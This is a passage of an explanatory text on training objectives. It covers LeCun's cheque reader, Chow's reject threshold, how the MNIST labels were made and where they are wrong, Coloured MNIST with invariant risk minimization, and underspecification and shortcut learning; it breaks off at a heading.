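About 4.7 per cent of amounts would then be wrong, nearly five times the bank's limit. To meet the limit without rejecting anything, the network would need an error rate of about 0.2 per cent per digit.

Errors on a real cheque are unlikely to be independent, because one person usually writes all the digits. LeCun and colleagues attribute most of LeNet-5's errors to ambiguous digits and to writing styles that were rare in the training set, and a person with an unusual style may well cause several errors in the same amount. If errors always came five to a cheque, 99.05 per cent of amounts would be read correctly. If no two errors ever fell on the same cheque, the figure would be 95.25 per cent. The assumption of independence is therefore close to the worst case. But MNIST digits come already separated, whereas the cheque reader has to separate the digits itself,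 and mistakes at that step caused about half of the second postal network's errors. The true figure for cheques could therefore lie outside that range.

### Training on whole cheques

The 1998 paper's answer was to apply the loss to the whole cheque. The developers first trained LeNet-5 on single characters, as usual, and put it into the cheque reader. They then trained parts of the complete system on images of whole cheques, each labelled only with the correct amount.

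The loss resembles the one that makes the ten digits compete in LeNet-5, with readings of a cheque in place of digits. A reading is one way of choosing a field, cutting it up and naming the pieces. Its total penalty $D_r$ is the sum of the penalties that the various steps assign along the way. If $A$ is the set of all readings that form a valid amount, and $C$ is the set of those that give the correct amount, the loss for one cheque is

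$$L = -\log \frac{\sum_{r \in C} e^{-D_r}}{\sum_{r \in A} e^{-D_r}}$$

The fraction is the system's estimate of the probability of the correct amount. For example, a cheque for 45 dollars might have three plausible readings. One gives 45 with a penalty of 4, another gives 45 from a different set of cuts with a penalty of 6, and the third gives 95 with a penalty of 3. The estimated probability of 45 is then 0.295, and the loss is 1.22. Training lowers the penalties of both readings of 45 and raises the penalty of 95.

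With this loss, nobody has to mark where one digit ends and the next begins, or decide whether the right half of a cut-up 4 should be labelled 1, because each label now applies to a whole cheque. A cut that leads to the wrong amount raises the loss, and one that leads to the right amount is good enough. Gradient descent needs smooth formulas, so the developers made each step's penalty a smooth function of its adjustable numbers. In practice, they could follow the slopes back from the amount only as far as the cutting step.

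The loss still leaves out much of what the bank wants. It treats an error of one cent the same as an error of 5,000 dollars, and it has no term for handing a cheque to a clerk.

LeCun and colleagues compared the system with its predecessor on 646 business cheques that the program had classed as machine-printed.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 68% | 1% | 31% |
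| 1998 system | 82% | 1% | 17% |

The number of cheques left for the clerks fell from about 200 to about 110. The error rate stayed the same, presumably because somebody set each system's confidence threshold to produce it. One per cent of 646 cheques is only six or seven errors, so the test can't show whether the two systems have slightly different error rates. The drop in rejections is far too large to be chance.

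Very little of this improvement came from training on whole cheques. LeCun and colleagues call its importance "only minor" in this task, since it adjusted only a small subset of the system's parameters. They attribute the improvement mainly to a larger network trained on more data, better use of the rules for what counts as a valid amount, and a design that made hand-written rules easy to test and tune.

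In the same paper, training on the larger unit did seem to help a program that read handwritten words on pen computers. The developers trained all of its parameters on whole words instead of single characters. With a dictionary of 25,461 words, the share of misread words fell from 4.6 to 3.2 per cent, or from about 41 errors to about 28 on a test set of 881 words. Without the dictionary, the share fell from 22.5 to 17 per cent, which is more convincing. However, the training on whole words also used 3,500 new examples, so some of the gain may have come from the extra data and not from the change of loss. Still, the contrast with the cheque reader makes sense, because a loss that is closer to the purpose can help only through the parameters that training can change.

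The 646 cheques are a poor guide to how well the system reads handwriting, because most of their amounts were printed. For mixtures of business and personal cheques, the paper claims only that the system was one of the first to cross the bank's threshold. NCR, which sold cheque-reading systems to banks, built it into its products, and several American banks used it from June 1996. LeCun and colleagues give the volume as millions of cheques per month in their introduction and millions per day in their results.

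### When to leave a cheque to a clerk

The system was worth using because it could reject cheques. Without rejection, its error rate of 4.7 per cent would have been well over the bank's limit. But rejecting too many cheques leaves the clerks with as much work as before, so the bank needs a rule for when to reject. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule.

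Suppose a misread amount costs the bank 1, in whatever unit it likes, and typing an amount by hand costs 0.05. A correct reading costs nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that the program's best answer for a cheque is right. The expected cost of giving that answer is

$$p \cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot 1 = 1-p$$

and the cost of rejecting the cheque is 0.05 whatever the amount turns out to be. Answering is cheaper when $1 - p < 0.05$, or

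$$p > 0.95$$

More generally, if a misread costs $c_e$ and a rejection costs $c_r$, the program should answer when $p > 1 - c_r/c_e$. The rule picks the cheaper option for each cheque separately, so no other rule based on the same probabilities can have a lower expected cost over all cheques. In the terms of *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, which treats more recent versions of the problem, the best strategy is to abstain whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. (This assumes that all misreads cost the same; a later case, on chest X-rays, drops that assumption.)

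The 0.95 threshold depends only on what the bank pays its clerks and what it loses through errors, and the network's training used neither figure. If misreads became five times as expensive, hand entry would cost 0.01 times as much as a misread, and the threshold would rise to 0.99. The program would then reject more cheques, even though the network's weights had not changed.

The published results show how much depends on these prices. The costs in the table below are multiples of the cost of one misread, and they exclude the price of the machine and any errors the clerks make.

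| Per 100 cheques | Cost if hand entry is 0.05 | Cost if hand entry is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks type every amount | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Reader with 4.7% errors and no rejections | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Bank's viability threshold (50% correct, 1% wrong, 49% rejected) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Previous system (68%, 1%, 31%) | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 1998 system (82%, 1%, 17%) | 1.9 | 1.2 |

At the higher price of hand entry, the reader without a reject option saves almost nothing, while the 1998 system saves more than 60 per cent. At the lower price, every reader in the table costs more than having no reader, including the 1998 system, which was a technical success. The bank could fix this by raising the threshold to 0.99. If the probabilities are accurate, every amount the program then supplies has an expected cost below 0.01, so the total cannot exceed the cost of typing everything by hand.

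The threshold applies to the whole amount, because that is what a clerk would have to type. Suppose the program instead accepted each digit whose probability of being right was just over 0.95. If the digits were independent, the probability that a five-digit amount was right could be only 0.77. For the amount to reach 0.95, five equally certain digits would each need a probability of about 0.99. A bank that applied Chow's rule digit by digit, even with the right prices, would therefore accept far too many cheques.

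The total penalty of the best reading is not a useful measure of confidence either. One cheque might have a best reading with a penalty of 3 and a rival at 4, and another a best reading with a penalty of 9 and no rival below 30. The second cheque has the larger penalty, but its reading is much safer. LeCun and colleagues solved this by reusing the formula for the whole-cheque loss, with the program's own answer in place of the label. On the 45-dollar cheque above, the best answer is 95, with a probability of 0.705. Under a threshold of 0.95, the cheque goes to a clerk and the bank avoids the error. The loss formula gives the probability, but the bank still has to choose the threshold.

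### Two ways to set the threshold

Chow's rule takes the probabilities as given, and so it works only as well as they do. A proper loss helps, since it rewards accurate probabilities. Even the old postal network's outputs had a meaning of this kind. In the second 1989 paper, the target was $+1$ for the correct digit and $-1$ for the others. Squared error is lowest at the mean, so if a digit is correct with probability $q$, the ideal output is

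$$q\cdot(+1) + (1-q)\cdot(-1) = 2q - 1$$

An output of 0.9 would then correspond to a probability of 0.95. The researchers instead used three cut-offs, for the highest output, the second highest and the difference between them, and adjusted all three until the errors fell to 1 per cent.

Real networks often report inaccurate probabilities. If a program reports 0.99 for images that it reads correctly only 70 per cent of the time, it will answer all of them, at an expected cost of 0.3 each, when a clerk would have cost 0.05. Temperature scaling can make a large difference, since it changes which answers clear the threshold, but one correction may not suit every class. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example,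 a program that is overconfident about 4s but not about 1s should need a higher reported probability to answer "4" than to answer "1". The paper reports an advantage for this method on remote-sensing images that combine data from several sensors.

The bank in the 1998 paper, however, set a limit of 1 per cent on errors instead of quoting a price for them. To meet such a limit, developers can sort a batch of labelled cheques by confidence and lower the threshold until the errors reach 1 per cent. They need the doubtful cheques to rank below the safe ones and the batch to resemble the cheques that come in later, but they don't need accurate probabilities.

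A limit still implies a price. Chow derived a general relation between errors and rejections, and the idea behind it is simple. Let $t$ be the highest chance of error that the program accepts, so that $t = 0.05$ for a threshold of 0.95. If the bank tightens the rule slightly, the cheques it newly rejects all have an error chance of about $t$. Rejecting an extra share $\Delta R$ of cheques therefore changes the error rate by

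$$\Delta E \approx -t\,\Delta R$$

At $t = 0.05$, another 100 rejections cost the bank 5 and prevent about five misreads, which would also have cost it 5. Suppose that keeping errors to 1 per cent requires $t = 0.1$. The last 100 cheques sent to the clerks would have included about ten misreads, so the bank is behaving as if a misread cost as much as ten hand entries. If a misread really costs as much as twenty, the 1 per cent limit is too loose. Someone at the bank could work this out from the test results without knowing anything about neural networks.

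Staffing can also determine the threshold. If the clerks can type only 17 of every 100 amounts, a threshold that sends them 30 is useless, whatever the prices. The bank will send them the 17 cheques with the least certain readings, so it should judge the classifier by how many of the misreads are among those. Shmueli (2019), in *Lift Up and Act! Classifier Performance in Resource-Constrained Applications*, discusses the difficulty of translating a practical objective into one for machine learning, and argues that how people judge a classifier should depend on the action they take with its output. Shmueli points out that a classifier with lower overall accuracy can do better when people act on only part of a ranked list.

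Something similar happened with digits when LeCun and colleagues replaced the last layer of LeNet-4, a slightly smaller relative of LeNet-5, with other classification methods. The raw error rate did not improve, but the rejection performance did. The new versions would have left less work for the clerks at the same accuracy, but comparing raw error rates would not have revealed this advantage.

Developers can include the cost of rejection in training. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2021) describes the usual method, which is to train a classifier first and then choose a confidence threshold by hand. Other methods, including modified support vector machines (an older type of classifier), learn when to abstain during training. If the loss in such a method includes the cost of rejection, the system has to be retrained when the clerks' wages rise, whereas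 with a separate threshold the bank only has to change one number.

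## The MNIST labels: who decides which digit is correct

Every error rate so far counts the disagreements between a program and a file of labels. LeCun and colleagues put the word "correct" in quotation marks when they define the loss function, which is apt because the correct digit is whatever the file records. Suppose the training file labels a clear image of a 4 as a 9, and the network gives 4 a probability of 0.98 and 9 a probability of 0.01. The cross-entropy is then 4.61, about 230 times the 0.020 it would be with the label 4, and gradient descent moves the weights towards reading this 4 as a 9. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) notes that a network that trains for long enough fits such labels. The labels are therefore part of the training objective, along with the formula. The choice of images is also part of it, since the average loss covers only those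 images.

### Whose handwriting

In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a data set on which to compare programs that read handwritten forms. NIST had thousands of the Bureau's field staff copy characters onto a form with room for 130 digits, 13 of each, and also collected forms from 500 high-school students in Maryland as a harder test (Wagstaff 2025, *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*).

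The students' digits were much harder to classify. Grother (1993), in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, trained a classifier on 450 writers from one group and tested it on batches of 50 new writers, either from the same group or from the other.

| Training digits | Error on employees' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students' | 3.5% | 3.8% |

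Grother describes the employees as motivated and the students as "variously motivated", and reports that crossed sevens were far more common among the students. The students were thus a real counterpart to the invented bank customers who cross their sevens in the earlier example.

NIST had meant the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing. LeCun and colleagues thought that the result of an experiment should not depend on which part of the data happens to serve for training, so they mixed the two. They put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, then topped up each with employees' digits to 60,000 images. They used only 10,000 of the test images, half from each group. The result is MNIST, short for "modified NIST". (The 1998 paper calls the employees' digits SD-3 and the students' SD-1. Those names are wrong, according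 to a later reconstruction of the data set by one of the paper's own authors.)

Drawing equally from census staff and teenagers is a decision about whose handwriting counts, and it affects the error rate. The program in the first row of the table would misread 4.25 per cent of an even mix, but only 2.2 per cent if nine digits in ten came from census staff. The error rate also depends on how often each digit appears. Wagstaff assembled artificial postal codes from the NIST images, each in one person's handwriting, and tried several programs trained on MNIST. A convolutional network had the lowest error rate for the United States as a whole, but a support vector machine did 5 percentage points better on codes from a sector in Colorado and Wyoming, and 11 points worse in Puerto Rico. Some of this variation may be chance, because each sector had only about a hundred test codes.

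Even accidents in preparing the images became part of the specification. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced every MNIST digit back to its NIST original and found a rounding error that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. Networks trained on correctly centred images do substantially worse on the standard test set, which has the same error.

The same work recovered the 50,000 test images that LeCun and colleagues had left out and that were later lost. By 2019, hundreds of publications had reported results on the other 10,000, and the recovered images could be used to measure the damage from this reuse. A version of LeNet-5 misclassified 0.82 per cent of the original 10,000 images and 1.08 per cent of the recovered ones. Other programs also did slightly worse on the recovered images, but their ranking hardly changed, and the top program stayed first. Reuse may not explain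 the whole gap, because the employees' half of the original 10,000 came from only 48 people with rather clean handwriting.

Yadav and Bottou explain that the ranking survived because all the programs are tested on the same images, so an easy or hard batch affects them alike. Suppose one program makes 200 errors in 10,000 and another makes 170, with 40 errors unique to the first and 10 to the second. We can then be 95 per cent confident that the second is better, even if this is one of more than 4,500 such comparisons. By contrast, after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first program's own error rate is half a percentage point, too wide to separate 2.0 from 1.7 per cent. Yadav and Bottou conclude that a change in the kind of data is far more dangerous than overuse of a good test set.

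### Three candidates for the correct digit

*Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training* (Wilkinson, Garris and Geist, 1992) describes the different ways the two halves of MNIST got their labels. For the employees' half, a program cut each form into single characters and labelled each one by its place in the string the writer was supposed to copy. The program cut 11.2 per cent of the characters wrongly, so many labels were wrong too. One laboratory worker then spent about six months looking at every image and keeping its label, changing it or throwing the image out.

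That was too slow to repeat. For the students' digits, NIST used a recognition program to assign the first labels, with about 90 per cent accuracy. Checkers then looked at screens of up to 1,024 images with the same label and marked those that did not belong. In a further round, people looked at the marked images one at a time and relabelled or rejected them. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a checker may accept a doubtful character as a 4 on a screen full of 4s, but would have called it a 9 in isolation. In such a case the label depends partly on the program's first label, and later researchers have judged their own programs against it.

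The correct digit could be the one the writer meant. The bank needs that digit because it should pay the amount the customer intended. Wilkinson and colleagues could not rely on the writer's intention, though they mention the view that nothing else ought to matter. Writers sometimes swap characters when they copy, and sometimes write wrong or ambiguous ones on purpose, "for reasons that have to do with being human". Two people can also draw the same shape and mean different digits, and no program that receives only the image can then be right about both. Wilkinson and colleagues illustrated this by drawing four shapes that together cover all ten digits. One could be a 1 or a 7, another a 3 or a 5, a third a 4 or a 9, and the last a 0, 2, 6 or 8.

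Information from outside the image can help identify an unclear digit. Wagstaff shows a five-digit number whose last digit might be a 9. The writer's 9 in the middle of the number looks different, which makes a 9 less likely, and the label is 5. A program that classifies one digit at a time has no access to this clue.

Another candidate is the digit that most readers see. Researchers can measure this by asking people, but the answer depends on whom they ask and, as the screens of 4s show, on how they present the image. The last candidate is the digit in the file, the only one used to compute the training loss or the test score.

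People usually agree with the MNIST labels. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people recognise essentially all the digits in MNIST, while a fair number of the postal digits used in earlier research look unrecognisable. This is partly because NIST's checkers threw out images they could not identify. The students' forms had room for 65,000 digits, and the collection includes 58,646 of them. Some of the missing ones were presumably blanks or badly cut characters, but others would have been the digits that a bank finds hardest to read.

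When the candidates disagree, a program can match the label in the file and still give the bank the wrong digit. Suppose a customer writes a 7 with such a short top stroke that everyone reads it as a 1. A checker would have labelled such an image 1, so a program that answers "1" is marked correct on the test, but the bank pays out the wrong amount.

### LeNet-5's mistakes and the mistakes in the file

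LeNet-5's test error settled at 0.95 per cent after about ten passes through the 60,000 training images. LeCun and colleagues then added 540,000 copies, randomly shifted, stretched, squeezed or slanted, and the error fell to 0.8 per cent. Each copy kept the label of its original without anyone checking it. The designers had in effect written into the training set the rule that a slanted 4 is still a 4. They had to choose the distortions carefully, because a 6 turned upside down would have become a 9 labelled 6.

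The improved network misread 82 test images, and the 1998 paper prints them all. LeCun and colleagues attribute most of the errors to ambiguous digits and rare writing styles, and add that humans can easily identify several of the misread digits. This is their own interpretation of the images, and they give no count for each cause. More examples of the rare styles should fix the errors they cause, but more training cannot settle which digit an ambiguous image shows.

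A wrong label can also make a correct answer count as a mistake. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used data sets, including MNIST. They took the probabilities for each test image from a version of their network that had not been trained on that image's label. For each digit they computed a threshold, the average probability that the network gave to that digit on images with that label. If the threshold for 4 is 0.97, and an image labelled 9 gets a probability of 0.98 for 4, the image counts as a likely 4. From such counts they estimated how many labels were wrong. They flagged that number of images, starting with those where the label's probability was furthest below that of the most probable other digit.

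Five paid online workers then looked at each flagged image next to clear examples of both digits, and chose the recorded digit, the network's digit, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The workers upheld the label on 85 of 100 flagged MNIST images. On the other 15, a majority chose the network's digit for ten and neither digit for three, and there was no majority for two.

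That makes 0.15 per cent of the test set, the lowest share among the ten data sets, which averaged at least 3.3 per cent. It is close to the figure of about 0.1 per cent that NIST gives for the labels in its full collection of digits and letters. The 0.15 per cent is a minimum, because nobody checked the images that the network had not flagged. On ImageNet, the large collection of photographs, Northcutt and colleagues had experts check a sample of unflagged images, and 16 per cent of those also had label errors. This raised their estimate for ImageNet from about 6 per cent to nearly 20 per cent.

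Fifteen doubtful labels hardly matter for a program with 82 errors, but they matter a good deal for the most accurate programs. Wagstaff gives the best published accuracy on the MNIST test set as 99.87 per cent, which is 13 errors. That program must have given the same label as the file for at least two of the 15 images on which the workers disagreed with the file. A program could improve on this score by reading digits better or by reproducing more of the file's mistakes, and we couldn't tell which from the score alone.

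Something like this does happen on ImageNet. Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 networks, but the ranking nearly reversed on the 1,428 photographs for which the workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first at matching the original, wrong labels and 29th at matching the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning the systematic mistakes of the people who labelled the data, but they leave the cause open. The result calls for some caution because a network of the ResNet family had picked out the photographs and proposed the corrections, which may favour similar networks.

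Later audits of ImageNet also found many wrong labels. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), the original and corrected labels differ on 8.09 per cent of 30,908 images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines groups of images that programs tend to get wrong. In one group, 32 per cent of the labels were actually wrong, but a pair of automated judges called only 17 per cent mislabelled. The images a program gets wrong are thus a good place to look for wrong labels, but people still have to do some of the checking.

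### Labels that record disagreement

A file with one digit per image has no room for the fact that readers disagree. Wilkinson and colleagues proposed an ideal in which each image has ten probabilities, one for each digit, taken over a given set of writers and readers. Most images would have a 1 and nine zeros, and most of the rest would be split between two digits. Developers can train on such labels by extending the cross-entropy:

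$$\ell = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \log p_k$$

where $q_k$ is the recorded share for digit $k$ and $p_k$ the probability that the network reports. If one digit has a share of 1, this is the ordinary loss.

When 70 per cent of readers call an image a 4 and 30 per cent call it a 9, the training target depends entirely on how the label file records their answers.

| What the file records | Probability of 4 that gives the lowest training loss |
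|---|---|
| The majority's answer | 1 |
| One random reader's answer, for this image alone | 1 or 0, depending on the reader |
| One random reader's answer for each of many similar images, which the network treats alike | 0.7 |
| The shares of all readers | 0.7 |

Recording the shares therefore stops the loss from rewarding false certainty on an isolated ambiguous image. Even a network that memorises every image minimises its loss by reporting 0.7. Using the shares can also reverse the direction of training. In a network that ends with a softmax, the slope of the loss with respect to a digit's score is $p_k - q_k$. If the network currently gives 4 a probability of 0.9, training on the majority label pushes the score for 4 up with a slope of magnitude 0.1, while training on the recorded shares pushes it down with a slope of magnitude 0.2.

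For the bank, the difference can determine whether the program answers "4" or passes the case to a clerk. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise say that if the ten probabilities are known, the best images to reject are those whose highest probability is lowest.

The labels are expensive. Ten readings of each training image would mean 600,000 readings and would still give only a rough estimate of a 70 per cent share, so it would make sense to spend the money on the doubtful images. Even if seven in ten readers see a 4, the share of people who mean a 4 when they draw that shape may differ, and the bank cares about what the writer meant. The definition in the 1992 report covers both readers and writers, but data on what writers meant is much harder to collect.

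Disagreement about which digit is correct also limits what an error rate can mean. At a conference that NIST held in 1992, one system misread 1.6 per cent of the students' digits and 21 others misread between 3.2 and 5.1 per cent. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate such figures until people have read the same characters, one at a time and without context. If human readers also disagreed with the file's labels on 1.6 per cent of the images, the best system might have had little room to improve.

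### Letters, blanks and the rubbish class

All of this assumes that the image is a digit. A classifier that picks the highest of ten outputs will assign a digit to any image, including a letter B or an empty box. The task defines no correct answer for these images, and the training loss has no term for them, so two networks with the same loss may well classify them differently. In a blank image, for example, every pixel is 0, so all the weights in the first layer are multiplied by zero. The output then depends only on the biases and the later layers, which training adjusted for classifying digits. The network might label every blank image "1", and the MNIST test error would not reveal it, because the test set is meant to contain only digits.

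Low confidence is an unreliable sign that an image is not a digit. A network shown a letter could assign a probability of 0.1 to each digit, but nothing in its training on digits requires it to. Even if it did, the output would be ambiguous, because Wilkinson and colleagues also assign some probability to all ten digits when an image is unintelligible. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 cannot distinguish "a digit, but no one can tell which" from "not a digit".

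The rubbish class in LeNet-5's second loss adds an eleventh possibility, but it has no training examples. If the constant $j$ is 10, a letter far enough from every template that all ten penalties are 20 or more would have a probability above 0.999 of being rubbish. But a B that looks enough like an 8 to have a penalty of 3 for that digit would be classified as an 8 with about the same confidence. LeCun and colleagues argue that templates are well suited to rejecting odd images because each template responds only to a limited region of inputs, and untypical images are more likely to fall outside it. That is plausible, but training on digits alone doesn't ensure it. The rubbish class also has no effect on the answer if the decision rule picks the digit with the lowest penalty.

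The cheque reader handles the problem more directly. It has classes for letters and punctuation, so a B has its own correct label, and the developers trained its rubbish class on real non-characters produced by bad cuts. Those examples cover the mistakes of one cutting program, but not a coffee stain or a character from another script. Developers who want a digit reader to reject letters and blanks can likewise add examples of them to the training set under an eleventh label. They then have to decide what else belongs under that label, and whether to include the detached right half of a 4, which may look exactly like a 1.

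## Coloured digits and noise images: how the loss and the learned rule come apart

Even with correct labels and a proper loss, training can produce a network that makes little use of a digit's shape. The network can lower its training loss by using any pattern in the pixels that predicts the labels. Ordinary MNIST images contain little besides the digit, so it is hard to tell from them which patterns a network uses. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) therefore added a second pattern in *Invariant Risk Minimization* by colouring the digits.

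### A network that sorts digits by colour

In the Coloured MNIST experiment, the task is to separate low digits (0 to 4) from high digits (5 to 9). Arjovsky and colleagues first labelled each image "low" or "high" according to its digit, then switched a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each digit according to its label, usually red for "high" and green for "low". A 3 relabelled "high" was therefore usually red.

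Colour agreed with the label on 80 per cent of the images in one training batch and 90 per cent in the other. It agreed on only 10 per cent of the test images, so a red digit there usually had the label "low".

| Network | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary training on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Training with the method that the paper proposes | 70.8% | 66.9% |

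The first network did far worse on the test images than guessing, which would give 50 per cent. The network that saw no colour did about as well as it could. Because the switched labels are random, a program that uses only shape can't average more than 75 per cent. This one scored 73.0 per cent, so it told low digits from high ones correctly about 96 per cent of the time.

Ordinary training favours colour because, over the two training batches together, colour predicts the label 85 per cent of the time and shape only 75 per cent. For a red 3, colour favours the label "high" by odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or 5.67 to 1, and shape favours "low" by 3 to 1. Colour and shape are independent given the label in this data set, so dividing the first odds by the second gives 1.89 to 1 in favour of "high", a probability of 0.65. For a red 8, where colour and shape agree, the probability of "high" is 0.94.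 The best program for these training batches therefore gives the answer that matches the colour, whatever the digit.

The same arithmetic gives the ideal scores of three possible rules:

| Rule | Training accuracy | Training cross-entropy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 0.562 | 75% |
| Colour only | 85% | 0.423 | 10% |
| Both, weighted to suit the training batches | 85% | 0.354 | 10% |

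Cross-entropy does reward the use of shape, because shape improves the probabilities. It just never changes the answer.

The trained network behaved much like the last of these rules. Its training accuracy was slightly above 85 per cent, presumably because it had memorised some of the training images. Its test accuracy was 17.1 per cent. A program would get the same score if it used shape on about one in nine of the test images where shape and colour conflict, and colour on the rest.

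Gradient descent worked as it should, because the rule it found has a much lower training loss than the one the designers intended. More images of the same kind would not have helped. A test set drawn from the training batches would not have revealed a problem either, because the colour rule scores 85 per cent there and the shape rule only 75.

This result depends a good deal on the switched labels. Without them, shape would predict every label and colour only 85 per cent of them, so the designers' rule would have the lower training loss. Coloured MNIST therefore shows what can happen, but provides little evidence of how often it does.

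### A penalty for unstable patterns

The method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose makes use of the difference between the two batches. Shape predicts the label equally well in both, while colour predicts it better in one than in the other. The method adds a penalty for relying on patterns whose relation to the label varies:

$$\sum_{e}\left[R_e(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

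Here $f$ is the network's score for an image, $R_e$ is the average loss in batch $e$, and $w$ is a number that multiplies the score. If scaling all the scores slightly up or down would lower the loss in any batch, the slope in the large brackets is nonzero and the penalty is positive. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

The colour-only program that best fits the two batches combined outputs a probability of 0.85. This is too high for the first batch, where it should be 0.80, and too low for the second, where it should be 0.90. Its penalty is 0.015 before multiplication by $\lambda$. A shape-only program outputs 0.75, which is right in both batches, so it has no penalty.

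| Rule | Total at $\lambda = 1$ | Total at $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1.12 | **1.12** |
| Colour only | 0.86 | 2.35 |
| Both | **0.72** | 1.37 |

With a large enough $\lambda$, the designers' rule has the lowest total of the three. The penalty adds information about the task that the labels could not provide, much as a penalty on the weights adds a preference for simple rules.

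It can do so only if the developers keep the batches apart. If colour had agreed with the label on 85 per cent of the images in each batch, it would have looked as stable as shape. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST discarded this kind of information when they mixed NIST's groups of writers, because mixing hides patterns that hold for one group but not for another.

Later work criticised the method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) shows how much its results depend on the images used to choose $\lambda$ and the other settings. The paper's benchmark trained programs on the same two kinds of batch and tested them on images where colour agreed with the label 10 per cent of the time.

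| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images coloured like the training batches | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Held-out images coloured like the test | 30.0% | 65.2% |

The result in the first row is expected, because a program that uses colour scores better than one that uses shape on held-out images from the training batches. Developers who pick the settings with the best score will therefore pick ones that let the program use colour again, which undoes the effect of the penalty. In the second row, the developers already have images in which the misleading pattern is reversed, and they could use these to detect the problem without any special method.

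*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) gives a theoretical analysis of the method under fairly natural assumptions and concludes that it will often do no better than ordinary training. It also proves that a network can come extremely close to the best possible value of the new objective and still rely on unstable patterns for most test images.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also reversed the roles in the experiment, so that colour had a stable relation to the label and shape had an unstable one. The method's weaknesses were easier to see in that version. The formula has no term for shape. It favours whatever relation is stable across the batches, which matched the designers' rule in the original experiment only because they had arranged the data that way.

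### Several rules with the same score

In Coloured MNIST the training data favour the wrong rule, so every run goes wrong in much the same way. The ordinary network's test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points over ten runs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. They mention a real example, a network that relied heavily on surgical ink to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the marks would be missing when a program was used to help make that judgement.

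Suppose instead that nobody had switched any labels and that colour had agreed with the label on every training image. A rule based on shape, a rule based on colour and a mixture of the two would all classify every training image correctly, along with every held-out image of the same kind. Neither the loss nor the test score would give any reason to prefer one of them. Which rule the classifier learned would depend on details that developers seldom think about, such as the random starting weights or the order of the images.

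D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many programs that do about equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when the programs behave differently in use, as they often do. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, the network that Hui and Belkin used in their comparison of losses, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training.

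| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| The same photographs, heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies of the network were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, though two copies gave different answers on 16 per cent of those photographs. On pixelated photographs, a copy one standard deviation above the average got 22.1 per cent right, and a copy one standard deviation below it got 17.3 per cent. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was little help in predicting its accuracy on pixelated ones.

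D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with a network meant for clinics, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions, again changing only the random starting weights in the last phase of training. The versions performed alike on the camera types in the training set. On a camera type outside the training set, their performance varied more, and two of them differed markedly in how well their predicted probabilities matched the outcomes.

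If the training images contain no crossed sevens, the seed might therefore determine how the bank's digit reader classifies them. Two programs with the same MNIST error could classify them differently, and someone would have to test both on crossed sevens to find out. But a new seed makes almost no difference to the colour rule, so the developers have to change the data or the objective to get rid of it.

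Writers on machine learning often call both problems shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. The colour rule fits the definition if the benchmark has the same colours as the training set.

When several rules fit the data, training is more likely to produce some than others. Misleading patterns are often simpler than the real one. For example, telling red from green takes a much simpler network than telling a 4 from a 5. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a small two-layer network. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative without the other. The data also contain a simpler pattern that correlates with the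 label in training but is not part of the true rule. The proof shows that the simple pattern competes with the true one during training and eventually suppresses it.

One popular repair method assumes that a network has learned the real pattern even if it mainly uses the shortcut, so developers need only change how much weight each gets. The 2026 paper describes such assumptions as far from trivial and, so far, without theoretical support. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) looked for the layers responsible for shortcuts in image classifiers and found that the whole network contributes. The early layers mostly pick up the misleading pattern, and the late layers mostly lose the real one. Developers therefore can't expect to fix every network by retraining the same layer.

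### A digit reader trained on noise

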